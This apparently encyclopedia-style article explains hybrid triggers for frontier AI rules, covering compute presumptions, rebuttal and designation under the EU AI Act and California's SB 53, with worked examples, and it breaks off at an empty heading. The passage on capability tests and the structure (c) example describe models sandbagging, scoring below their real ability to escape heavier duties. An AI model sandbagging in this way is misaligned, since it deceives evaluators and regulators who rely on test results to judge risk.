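# Triggers for frontier AI rules that combine a compute presumption with capability-based designation

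## What a hybrid trigger is and which problems it solves

A hybrid trigger is a clause in a law or treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) that determines which AI models, and which of the companies that build them, have to follow the rules. Such rules mostly target frontier models, the small group of general-purpose models with the strongest abilities at a given time, because lawmakers fear that these could contribute to mass casualties or enormous economic damage. The clause presumes that the rules cover any model whose training took more than a stated amount of computation. A developer can try to show that its model is not a frontier model, and a public body can add a model that is below that threshold but has dangerous abilities.

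The best-known clause of this type is in the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which imposes extra duties of testing, risk reduction, incident reporting and security on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. *Recital 111* in the Act's preamble, published by the AI Act Service Desk, explains that the amount of computation is "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" and that the European Commission, the EU's executive, should also be able to designate individual models that are equally capable. In the United States, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, now defunct, required developers to report to the government above a higher threshold of 10^26 operations, but it had no procedure for disputing whether an individual model should be covered.

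If lawmakers draw the line too broadly, relatively benign models face needless regulation, as the Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out. Dangerous models escape if the line is too narrow. Some errors of both kinds are unavoidable because most risks rise gradually, while a threshold sets a single cutoff. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concludes that a usable threshold has to be a compromise between what deserves scrutiny and what can be measured. A hybrid trigger starts from that compromise and is meant to correct the worst errors one model at a time.

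### Training compute, and why lawmakers count it

An AI model is essentially a long list of numbers, called parameters. Developers train it by passing data through it and adjusting the parameters a little each time. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. The usual unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single arithmetic step on numbers with decimals.

FLOP measures the total number of operations, not their speed. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) illustrates this with Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second. One such chip running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations, so reaching the EU's threshold of 10^25 would take about 53,000 chip-weeks, or 5,300 chips running for ten weeks. A real training run would need rather more, because chips fall short of their rated speed.

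Training compute appeals to lawmakers partly because a developer can estimate it before training begins. A common rule of thumb for a standard language model is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens (the word fragments a model processes) and then by six. With 200 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens, this gives 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, just over the EU figure. Companies already make such estimates to budget for large runs, which tie up tens of thousands of chips. An early estimate lets a regulator ask for precautions that only make sense during training, such as protecting the unfinished model against theft.

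Training compute is also easy to calculate from the model's design or from records of hardware use, and the resulting figure means roughly the same thing at every company. A high threshold excludes most start-ups and university groups because large runs are expensive. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^25 run costs about $7 million and for a 10^26 run about $70 million, based on an optimistic 2024 price for renting chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) likewise argues that the burden would be limited because only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, and only once or twice a year.

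Finally, outsiders can in principle verify compute more easily than most alternatives. The company that rents out the chips can see how much computation a customer used without seeing the customer's data or the model's design. But according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the regimes in force or proposed in the jurisdictions it compares, including the EU and the United States, rely on figures that developers report themselves, and none has an independent technical means of confirming that a reported figure is right or that a developer has disclosed every relevant run.

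### Why compute is only a proxy for danger

Training compute is a proxy for danger, and Heim and Koessler describe the steps that link the two. More training compute tends to lower a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts its training text or similar text. Researchers call these regularities scaling laws. Lower loss tends to go with greater abilities, and greater abilities tend to go with greater risk. Because each link is only a tendency, some information is lost at each step. To use invented numbers, if every step had a correlation of 0.8 and the errors at each step were unrelated, the correlation between compute and risk would be only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.5.

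The last step, from capability to harm, is probably the weakest. How much harm a capable model can do depends on who wants to misuse it, whether the same ability helps defenders more than attackers, and how well society copes with failures. A count of operations measures none of these. Specialised models also don't fit the pattern. AI tools for biology generally need about a hundred times less compute than general-purpose models, which is why the Biden order set a separate threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Heim and Koessler were unsure whether compute was a good indicator of risk even for these tools, because data quality matters more for them.

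Capability tests measure dangerous abilities more directly than a compute count does, but they make a poor first filter. The most basic problem is that there is nothing to test until training is under way, when it is already too late for some precautions. According to Recital 111 of the EU AI Act, a model's full range of abilities may be better understood only after its release. Thorough tests also take a great deal of expert work, and a regulator that relied on them alone would first have to find every model that might need one.

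A capability test can show that a model has an ability, but a failed test may only mean that the testers prompted the model badly, since small changes in wording can produce large changes in the answers. Researchers disagree about which tests are adequate, and a company can pick the ones that suit it. A model may also score below its real ability, by the developer's choice or its own, which is called sandbagging. A developer may therefore be able to stay under a test-score threshold without giving up the ability, whereas staying under a compute threshold requires training with less compute, which for a given method produces a weaker model.

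Heim and Koessler proposed matching the burden of a duty to the strength of the evidence behind it. A crude measure that is easy to apply should trigger only light duties, such as notifying the regulator and carrying out an evaluation. A better measure that takes more work can then determine whether heavier duties apply. They called the compute figure an "initial filter" and compared it to the US Environmental Protection Agency's practice of first checking whether a contaminant exceeds some concentration and only then doing a full risk assessment.

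### How the argument has held up

Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relation between compute and risk was too unstable to be a basis for regulation. Heim and Koessler replied that this misunderstood the purpose of compute thresholds, which was to select models for a closer look. Matteo Pistillo and co-authors also examined these thresholds in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. The following year, *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) described their purpose as "pre-selecting" models that might be dangerous and called the method simple and clean but imprecise. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of proposals for agreements between states, likewise describes thresholds as an initial filter.

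Since then, the main change has been in the evidence about models that a compute threshold misses. In 2024 Heim and Koessler thought it safe to count only pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text, because later fine-tuning typically used about 1% as much compute. They also expected any weakening of the link between compute and risk to be gradual. Then developers began to train models to reason through problems step by step. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) warned that the EU's compute threshold might no longer capture the source of such models' abilities.

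*Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*, published in 2025 by Epoch AI with policy writers at Google DeepMind, estimates how much a model's capabilities can improve with little additional training compute. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a set of very hard science questions, while the earlier GPT-4o scored 48%. Assuming that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o, which is a guess, the reasoning training probably used less than a tenth of GPT-4o's pre-training compute. Using the same amount of compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference. The paper also discusses distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one, and regulators usually count only the compute used to train the small model. The paper still supports using compute to identify which models deserve scrutiny, but warns that it may become less reliable even for that.

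Pistillo and Villalobos identified four ways to get frontier abilities while staying below a compute threshold, as *Beyond Training* (2026) recounts. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, expand an existing model, or let the finished model do much more computation each time it answers. The last method adds no training compute, and *Beyond Training* finds that no existing regime attaches a duty to it. This weakens the 2024 claim that compute is hard to get around, though compute can still be measured early and cheaply.

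On 4 December 2026, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reported this in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). A rule based only on that threshold would therefore have missed some of the most capable models in the world. McCandlish favoured a lower threshold and argued that rules should consider what models can do as well as how much compute was used to train them.

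Other early measures also have gaps. Loss tracks ability more directly than compute does, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that companies use it to set common limits. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea but noted that pretraining loss does not reflect later reinforcement learning, in which models learn skills such as solving science problems and writing code. A count of pre-training compute would miss the same gains.

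These works all keep compute as the first filter. Together, though, they make it hard to defend a compute threshold as the only trigger, and the case for adding a second route to designation is much stronger than it was in 2024.

### Presumption, rebuttal, exemption and designation

In law, a rebuttable presumption is a conclusion drawn from a stated fact unless the affected party proves otherwise. In many countries a court will presume that a person who has been missing for seven years is dead, but the presumption falls if the person turns up alive. A voting age, by contrast, is a fixed line. A seventeen-year-old cannot gain the vote by proving unusual maturity, because the rule depends only on age.

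For AI models, the known fact is that training compute exceeded the compute threshold, and the presumed conclusion is that the model belongs in the regulated class. Under the EU Act, the conclusion is that the model has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and so counts as a model with systemic risk. A rebuttal is the developer's evidence against that conclusion, and an exemption is the deciding body's decision to accept the rebuttal. A developer can therefore file a strong rebuttal and still be bound by every duty until the body rules on it. A differently drafted clause could suspend those duties in the meantime.

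Designation is a decision by a public body that the rules cover a particular model or developer. It is mainly meant for models below the compute threshold, where the body has to justify its decision.

A fixed compute threshold determines who must comply, whereas the threshold in a hybrid trigger determines who bears the burden of proof. If tests for dangerous capabilities are inconclusive, a model above the threshold stays covered because its developer has not proved it harmless, while a model below it stays exempt because the public body has not proved it dangerous. Capability tests are often inconclusive, so the burden of proof will settle many cases.

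### Three structures

Drafters have combined these elements in different ways, which are easier to compare as formulas. C means that the model's training compute exceeds the threshold, E that the deciding body has granted an exemption after a rebuttal, and D that it has designated the model. S is a second condition, such as one on the developer's revenue, and T is a test result that shows dangerous abilities.

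- **Structure (a), presumption with designation:** covered = (C AND NOT E) OR D
- **Structure (b), conjunctive test:** covered = C AND S
- **Structure (c), figure then test:** duty to test = C; heavier duties = C AND T

The EU Act follows structure (a). Under this structure, exemptions can correct false alarms and designations can correct misses. These decisions can also introduce new errors, because the body making them may exempt a dangerous model whose developer argued well or designate a harmless model after a scare. Each correction also requires staff, evidence and time, which a fixed threshold does not.

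D is outside the brackets in the formula above, so a designation overrides an earlier exemption. If the formula were (C OR D) AND NOT E, a developer could keep an earlier exemption despite new evidence of danger, until the body formally withdrew it.

In structure (b), a model is covered only if it meets both conditions. The second is normally a fact about the company, such as its revenue, which accountants can establish without making a judgment about the model. This makes the rule quick and predictable, and it exempts small developers. But requiring a second condition can only shrink the set of covered models. It removes some false alarms but cannot correct any misses, and it adds a miss whenever a dangerous model meets the first condition but its developer does not meet the second. The number of added misses depends on how closely the second condition tracks danger, and a company's revenue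 is a weak indicator of what its model can do.

Heim and Koessler recommend structure (c). For the heavier duties, it has the same logical form as (b), but its second condition is a fact about the model itself. A harmless model above the compute threshold must be evaluated but avoids the heavier duties. The test introduces new errors, because a model that sandbags, or that the testers question badly, escapes those duties with an official result in its favour. A model below the threshold is never tested, however capable it is, so this structure doesn't prevent the kind of miss that McCandlish described.

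One structure can be nested inside another. Heim and Koessler read the EU Act as (a) with something like (c) inside it, because the codes of practice that add detail to the Act can make the required safety measures depend on evaluation results.

### Forty models

To illustrate these effects with invented numbers, suppose 10 of 40 models are dangerous and the rest are harmless. Twelve models exceed the compute figure, and 8 of those are dangerous. The figure alone therefore produces 2 misses and 4 false alarms.

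To add the corrections, we assume that rebuttal frees 3 of the 4 harmless models above the figure and that designation finds 1 of the 2 dangerous models below it. Alternatively, we assume that a revenue condition drops 3 of the 12 models, one of them dangerous. For structure (c), we assume that the test clears all 4 harmless models but that one of the 8 dangerous ones avoids detection by sandbagging.

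| Rule | Models covered | Dangerous models covered | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute figure alone | 12 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| Figure with rebuttal | 9 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Figure with designation | 13 | 9 | 1 | 4 |
| Structure (a): both corrections | 10 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| Structure (b): figure and revenue | 9 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Structure (c): heavier duties after a test | 7 | 7 | 3 | 0 |

The revenue condition raises the share of covered models that are dangerous from 8 in 12 (67%) to 7 in 9 (78%), so a regulator's work is better targeted, but it lowers the share of dangerous models that the rules reach from 80% to 70%. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. If one miss does as much harm as k false alarms, the total harm is equivalent to 2k + 4 false alarms under the figure alone and 3k + 2 under the revenue version, so the revenue version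 is better only when k is below 2. For rules meant to prevent mass casualties, it is hard to see how k could be that small.

The same calculation works for the other rows. Structure (c), with its one successful sandbagger, has a total of 3k, which is lower than the total for the figure alone only when k is below 4, and this leaves out the burden of running 12 evaluations. Structure (a) has a total of k + 1, which is lower for any value of k, but only because the example assumes that the deciding body makes no mistakes. If rebuttal is used on its own and the body wrongly exempts one dangerous model along with the 3 harmless ones, the total becomes 3k + 1. That single mistake makes rebuttal worse than the figure alone if misses are weighted heavily enough (k above 3).

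Testing all 40 models and ignoring compute would not obviously do better. With a test that is right nine times in ten, the regulator would miss 1 of the 10 dangerous models and wrongly flag 3 of the 30 harmless ones. That is slightly worse than structure (a), and it would require 40 evaluations.

The two corrections in structure (a) also require very different work from the deciding body. Developers have a reason to file rebuttals, so the body only has to review the ones it receives, at most 12 in the example. To make designations, it has to find the 2 dangerous models among the 28 below the figure, and the developers of those 28 have no duty to report anything unless the law adds one. Real caseloads could be much larger for both corrections. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed the EU's figure by the end of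 2028, and developers could in theory file a rebuttal for every one.

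## Setting the compute figure and keeping it current

How many models a compute threshold covers depends on both the figure and which compute developers must count toward it. If the law doesn't specify what counts, two companies could train identical models and report quite different totals. The most detailed counting rules so far are in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

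### Which operations count

Under the Commission's general rule, developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, including any step that changes the model's parameters. Reinforcement learning therefore counts as well as pre-training. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) takes a similar approach but names the stages. The text published by the California Department of Technology defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the original run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications. SB 53 counts integer operations as well as floating-point ones, so a developer cannot avoid the law by training with integer arithmetic.

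SB 53's definition does not mention synthetic data, which is training material produced by an AI model. The Commission wants developers to count the operations used to generate it. If a model writes 100 samples and the developer trains on only the best 10, the operations for all 100 count. Synthetic data that anyone can download is exempt, because a developer may be unable to tell it apart from other public text. A developer could exploit this exemption by publishing its synthetic data before using it, though its competitors would then get the data too.

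When a developer merges several models into one, the training compute of all of them counts toward the merged model's total. Merging two models trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP each therefore gives a total of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is over the EU figure even though merging takes almost no computation.

The Commission treats distillation more leniently. A developer doesn't have to count the compute used to train the large "parent" model, only the compute used to generate any unpublished data that comes from it. Generating text takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, so a parent with a trillion parameters that generates 500 billion tokens adds 2 × 10^12 × (5 × 10^11) = 10^24 FLOP to the small model's count, even if the parent took 10^26 FLOP to train. This leaves a gap, but counting the parent's training in full would be worse, because every small model distilled from that parent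 would then exceed 10^25 FLOP, including ones that run on a phone and can do very little.

Developers can also leave out safety tests, failed experiments that contributed only to staff knowledge, and the training of reward models, which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning. The Commission expects this list to change as methods change. That is a good reason to put the general rule in the law and the list in guidance, which a regulator can revise much faster.

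### A worked count

The guidelines accept two methods for estimating training compute. A developer can multiply the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the share of that speed achieved. Or it can estimate the number of operations from the model's design, at roughly six per parameter per training token.

In a hypothetical case, a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens. These include 1 trillion tokens of synthetic data, which the developer selected from 4 trillion generated by an in-house model of the same size. During reinforcement learning, the new model generates another trillion tokens of attempted answers and is trained on them. Generating these answers takes two operations per parameter per token, and training on them takes six.

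| Stage | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 6 × 10^11 × (1.5 × 10^13) | 9.0 × 10^24 |
| Generating synthetic data | 2 × 10^11 × (4 × 10^12) | 0.8 × 10^24 |
| Reinforcement learning | (2 + 6) × 10^11 × 10^12 | 0.8 × 10^24 |
| Total | | 1.06 × 10^25 |

This model exceeds the EU figure only when the count includes compute beyond pre-training. The guidelines also allow an error of 30% either way, so the true total could be between 7.4 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25. To keep developers from resolving that doubt in their own favour, a drafter could require them to report the top of the range.

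The rule of thumb works for "dense" models, which use every parameter on every token. Many large models send each token through only part of the network, and for these the developer should multiply by the number of parameters used per token. If a model has a trillion parameters but uses 50 billion per token, multiplying by the total would overstate the compute twentyfold.

### When to count, and when a modified model is new

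The Commission expects developers to estimate the total compute before the main pre-training run starts and to track it afterwards. It treats everything a developer does to a model after that run starts, including updates after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. A model that had used 9 × 10^24 FLOP by its release will therefore cross the threshold once later updates add another 10^24. Without this rule, a developer could split one long training effort into several named versions and keep each below the threshold. SB 53 also includes planned compute, since it covers a developer that "has used, or intends to use" enough compute.

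Changes by a different company need a separate rule, because thousands of businesses fine-tune other people's models and few of them could meet a frontier developer's duties. The Commission considers such a company responsible for a new model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification uses more than one-third of the compute that trained the original, which is 2 × 10^25 FLOP for an original trained with 6 × 10^25. If the original is a model with systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one also has high-impact capabilities, and the modifier takes on the heavier duties.

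The limit is a fraction because training on the same extra data takes more compute for a larger model. If the number of parameters stays the same, one-third of the original compute allows training on about one-third as many tokens as the original training used, whatever the model's size. A modifier that doesn't know the original's training compute and can't estimate it must use one-third of the legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk this is about 3.3 × 10^24, one-sixth of the true limit in the example. The original developer can therefore lower the limit for modifiers by keeping its training compute secret.

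SB 53 seems to have no equivalent. It defines a frontier developer as one that has itself used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations, so a company that used 9 × 10^25 to improve someone else's model would not qualify.

The one-third threshold is high. If OpenAI built o1 by training GPT-4o to reason, that training probably took less than a tenth of GPT-4o's original compute. A company that made a similar improvement to another developer's model would stay well under the threshold. The Commission could still hold it responsible, because the one-third test is only indicative, but the company would have had no clear warning. The guidelines also don't explain what happens when several companies in a row each add 30%.

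The alternative is to look at how the modification changed the model's behaviour. The European Commission announced in October 2025 that its Joint Research Centre had released six external studies to support the Act. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* deals with the compute figure, and another study sets out a framework for deciding from changes in behaviour whether a modified model is new. The experts' work informed the guidelines, which nevertheless kept compute as the everyday test. A small company can work out a fraction of compute in an afternoon but would need a testing programme to compare the behaviour of two models.

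### How the figure ages

Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts many tests on a common scale and estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If an ability took F operations when lawmakers set the figure, and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, the ability takes F/g^t operations after t years.

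The table applies this to an ability that initially took 10^25 FLOP, at sixfold a year and at a more cautious threefold. It also gives an estimate of the share of models with that ability that a fixed figure of 10^25 would miss. The estimate uses an invented assumption about the number of smaller models, which is that each tenfold reduction in compute triples the number of models at or above that level. After one year at sixfold, the ability is within reach of 2.35 times as many models as the figure covers, so the figure misses 1.35 out of every 2.35, or 57%.

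| Years | Compute needed (sixfold) | Share missed | Compute needed (threefold) | Share missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^25 | 0% | 10^25 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^24 | 57% | 3.3 × 10^24 | 41% |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10^23 | 82% | 1.1 × 10^24 | 65% |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10^22 | 92% | 3.7 × 10^23 | 79% |

Even at the slower rate, if the figure stays fixed, the presumption will miss most models with the original ability within two years, and regulators will have to find them through designation. These shares are probably too high, because they rest on the assumptions that every developer uses the latest methods and that an efficiency gain works equally well for small and large models. On the other hand, progress may have sped up. Cotra and Denain (2026) report in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in 2022–2025,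 though measures of ability have not accelerated to the same extent.

All this matters most for a rule aimed at a fixed level of danger, such as the ability to help someone build a biological weapon. By contrast, the Commission expects the EU Act's standard of high-impact capabilities to rise as the most advanced models improve, so a 2026 model that only matches the best models of 2024 may not need designating.

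Under the EU's definition, the figure also becomes too low as the largest training runs grow, because more and more models exceed 10^25 without being anywhere near the frontier. Epoch AI concluded from its projections that regulators using a compute threshold must either handle a large number of models or raise the threshold over time. If the figure stays at 10^25, the Commission will have to deal with more rebuttals from providers of models above it while also searching for efficient models below it.

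### What Anthropic's disclosure means for 10^26 and 10^25

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in a post that most Claude models released in 2026, including some at the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. Kaplan attributed this to rapid algorithmic progress and argued that training compute was no longer a sufficient indicator of a model's capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan also wrote that public estimates of the models' training compute had typically been too high.

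A threshold of 10^26 is already too high to cover most of the year's Claude models, so they are not "frontier models" under SB 53. Anthropic is still a frontier developer if it has trained even one model above the threshold, but the duties that apply to each frontier model don't cover its models below the threshold.

A figure of 10^25 works better, at least for now. A model that took 3 × 10^25 FLOP is well below California's line but at three times the EU's. Anthropic did not give a number for each model, so some could be below 10^25 as well. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take 10^25 in about 15 months. If it falls threefold a year, that will take just over two years. Leading developers tend to use such savings to build stronger models, so their runs may well stay above the EU figure. Companies a year or two behind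 could fall below it with models as capable as today's Claude.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called the news "really bad" for international agreements that rely on verifying compute. The post pointed out that Anthropic's totals include reinforcement learning, so better counting rules would not bring these models back over the line. Another commenter drew the conclusion that secret projects would be easier than the designers of such agreements had assumed, and that a pause in AI development could not last as long.

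Vladimir Nesov replied that "most" models need not include the strongest ones. He guesses that Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's most capable models, took 3 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and that methods discovered since then are three times as efficient. If so, matching it would still take 10^26 FLOP, and a stronger model would take more. A compute rule could then still cover the most dangerous models, but the margin is thin, and another year of progress at either rate would eliminate it.

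The other reply is to lower the figure, as McCandlish proposed. Heim and Koessler had already advised regulators in 2024 to update thresholds and add other measures as the technology changed. An AI safety bill written by Anthropic and circulating in the US Congress uses 10^25 FLOP, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, who has advised the Trump administration on AI, objected that this would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his argument that leading models take about 10^27 FLOP, 100 times the proposed figure. Kaplan's post, which appeared four days after those remarks, weakens them considerably. If some frontier models take less than 10^26 FLOP, they use less than ten times the proposed figure. But Sacks's worry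 about smaller companies doesn't depend on where the frontier is, because a 10^25 run gets cheaper every year.

### Lowering or raising the figure

McCandlish and Sacks worry about opposite errors. Lowering the compute figure brings in both dangerous and harmless models, but most of the added models are harmless because small models are more numerous and, on average, weaker. Raising it exempts some of each, and more of the exempted models are dangerous.

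In the earlier example of 40 models, 12 exceeded the figure, and the rule had 2 misses and 4 false alarms. If a lower figure adds 10 models, one of them dangerous, the rule has 1 miss and 13 false alarms. This change is worthwhile if a miss does more than 9 times as much harm as a false alarm. If a higher figure instead drops 5 of the 12 models, 3 of them dangerous, the rule has 5 misses and 2 false alarms, which is an improvement only if a miss does less harm than a false alarm.

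A low figure is much easier to defend when developers can rebut the presumption. If rebuttal frees three out of four harmless models in every case, the lower figure is worthwhile once k exceeds 2.25. However, it also means that up to 22 developers may file rebuttals, compared with 12 before. A drafter who expects the deciding body to be well staffed should therefore choose a lower figure than one who expects it to be slow.

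### Ways to update it

The EU leaves the decision to the Commission. Article 51(3) of the Act requires it to amend the figure through delegated acts, which change details of a law without a full legislative procedure. Under Article 97, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, then have three months to object, and either can extend this by another three. An objection from either one blocks the change, and either can also revoke the Commission's power to make such changes. A delay of six months is tolerable. If the compute needed for a given ability falls sixfold a year, it falls by a factor of about 2.4 in that time.

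The updating provision is weak because the Commission has to amend the figure only "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, with no deadline. The Act also doesn't specify whether the figure should be raised or lowered. Of its two examples of technological change, algorithmic improvements are a reason to lower the figure, while more efficient hardware is a reason to raise it, because it makes large runs affordable to more companies. AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51* still gives the figure as 10^25 in the text as of 27 July 2026, after a package of amendments known as the Digital Omnibus. No draft delegated act to change the figure appears to be public.

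California requires its Department of Technology to recommend every year whether to update SB 53's definitions, and State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists the first report as due by 1 January 2027. The law directs the department to favour definitions that developers can apply early and simply and that outsiders can verify, which will tend to favour compute over capability tests. A fixed date makes the question harder to ignore, but the report only advises the Legislature. An earlier version of the bill would have let the Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but lawmakers removed that power, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly. The department stopped taking public input for the first report on 1 June 2026, six months before Kaplan's post, so that input could not address it.

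An automatic formula would avoid the delay. The law could divide the figure by three every year, for example, and developers could plan around the result. But a mistake in the rate compounds. If the law divides by three when it should divide by six, the figure will be twice as high as it should be after one year and eight times as high after three. The opposite mistake would make it too low by the same factors. Dividing by six every year would also lower the figure from 10^25 to 10^23 in about two years and seven months. The Commission starts to regard models as general-purpose at 10^23, so almost every general-purpose model would then be in the class meant for the most advanced. A formula therefore needs a floor, and someone needs the power to correct the rate.

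Finally, the law could set the figure at a fraction of the largest known training run, such as one-tenth. This suits the EU's moving standard and keeps the number of covered models fairly steady. It works badly if the law targets a fixed level of danger, because each new record would exempt older models that are no less dangerous than before. It also requires reliable information about the largest run. If the regulator believes that run took 10^27 FLOP when it took 3 × 10^26, the threshold will be 10^26 instead of 3 × 10^25. Kaplan's remark about public estimates suggests that such overestimates will be common. A developer could also raise the threshold for everyone with one wasteful run, and a smaller company planning a training run could not be sure of its status until its largest rival had finished.

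For a rule aimed at a fixed danger, the best of these options is probably a yearly review by a body that can change the figure, with a slow automatic reduction if that body does not act. The EU has a body with this power but no fixed review schedule, while California requires a yearly review by a body that cannot change the figure. A figure set by treaty would also be harder to update, because a change might need the votes of many states.

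## Notifying a model and rebutting the presumption

While the EU threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP, a developer whose model exceeds it but is far from the frontier has to ask the Commission for an exemption. Under Article 52 of the AI Act, the developer must notify the Commission of the model and may attach a rebuttal (European Commission, *Article 52*, text as of 27 July 2026).

### The two-week notice

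The developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission from the day the model's training compute passes 10^25 FLOP, or from the day "it becomes known" that it will. The deadline usually runs from the second date, because the Commission expects a notice once the developer can reasonably foresee that the model is likely to exceed the threshold. If a company approves a plan for a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP on 1 March, its notice is due by 15 March, even if training doesn't start until April. A company planning a smaller run has nothing to notify, but if it later decides to extend training past 10^25 FLOP, the two weeks start on the day it decides.

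The notice can be short. It gives the estimated compute to two significant figures and explains how the developer made the estimate, including any approximations. Developers submit it through EU SEND, a secure document platform, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. They don't have to describe what the model can do unless they want to rebut the presumption. The Commission may therefore learn from the notice alone that a large model exists, but not how dangerous it might be.

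If a developer fails to notify, the Commission can designate the model when it finds out. Since August 2026 it can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €200 million, 3% is €6 million, so the limit is €15 million. Failing to notify doesn't postpone the heavier duties, which apply from the moment the model met the condition.

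### The burden of proof, and duties in the meantime

Article 52(2) requires a rebuttal to contain "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that the model, exceptionally and because of its specific characteristics, does not present systemic risks. Article 52(3) requires the Commission to reject arguments that do not meet this standard. The Commission's guidelines place the burden of producing evidence on the developer.

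It is less clear how strong the evidence has to be. The Act requires the developer to "demonstrate" its point. In the guidelines, the Commission plans to check whether the arguments are "manifestly calling into question" the presumption, a phrase also used in the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on large online platforms. That sounds easier than disproving the presumption, but "manifestly" suggests that a reasonable doubt is not enough. Until the Court of Justice rules on the point, a rebuttal with inconclusive test results will probably fail.

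Before rejecting a rebuttal, the Commission must send the developer a draft of its decision, hear the developer's response and give it access to the file. The Commission must give reasons whichever way it decides. But Article 52 sets no deadline for the decision, and filing a rebuttal does not suspend the heavier duties. If the Commission accepts the rebuttal, those duties end on the day it informs the developer.

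Suspending the duties during review would be worse than keeping them in force, even though keeping them seems harsh on the developer of a harmless model. In the earlier example of 40 models, 12 exceeded the figure and 8 of those were dangerous. If a rebuttal suspended the duties, all 12 developers would have a reason to file one. If they all did, each month of review would leave 8 dangerous models outside the rules, whereas the EU's approach leaves 4 harmless models under unnecessary duties. Suspension is better only if a miss does less than half as much harm as a false alarm. A deadline for the decision would limit how long the 4 harmless models face unnecessary duties while keeping the 8 dangerous ones under the rules.

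### What the developer can argue

A developer's main argument against the presumption is that its model lacks high-impact capabilities. The Commission expects such a rebuttal to include results on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. If training is unfinished, the developer can submit forecasts, for example from a scaling analysis. For this analysis, the developer trains several small models in the same way, measures how their scores rise with compute and extends the trend to the size of the planned model.

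The Commission also strongly advises developers to describe anything else that could affect the model's abilities, such as its design, its training data and methods, the tools it will use and how much text it can handle at once. The Commission will consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, and whether that amount of compute still indicates a leading model. If two models have identical scores, the presumption should therefore be easier to rebut for one trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP than for one trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP.

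A developer cannot rebut the presumption by pointing to its model's safeguards. If a model refuses dangerous requests, the Commission considers that the systemic risk is still there and that the developer is managing it. This position makes practical sense because users can sometimes get around a model's refusals through prompting, and anyone who obtains its parameters may be able to remove the refusals with further training. An exemption based on safeguards would also end the developer's duty to maintain and test them.

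Removing dangerous material, such as advanced virology papers, from the training data is harder to classify. It is a safety measure, but it may also prevent the model from ever acquiring the dangerous ability. The European Commission allows a rebuttal if the model would present no systemic risks "even without implemented safety and security measures", and the guidelines list data curation among the facts that bear on capability. Filtering could therefore support a rebuttal if tests show that the model lacks the knowledge. The developer would also have to show that the model can't look it up with a search tool.

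In principle, a developer can also concede that its model has high-impact capabilities but argue that it presents no systemic risks for what the European Commission calls "other reasons". It is hard to think of many such reasons when safeguards are excluded. The Commission's examples of systemic risk include help with chemical or biological weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, and a model that matches the best in the world will usually be relevant to at least one of them.

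### When the frontier moves on

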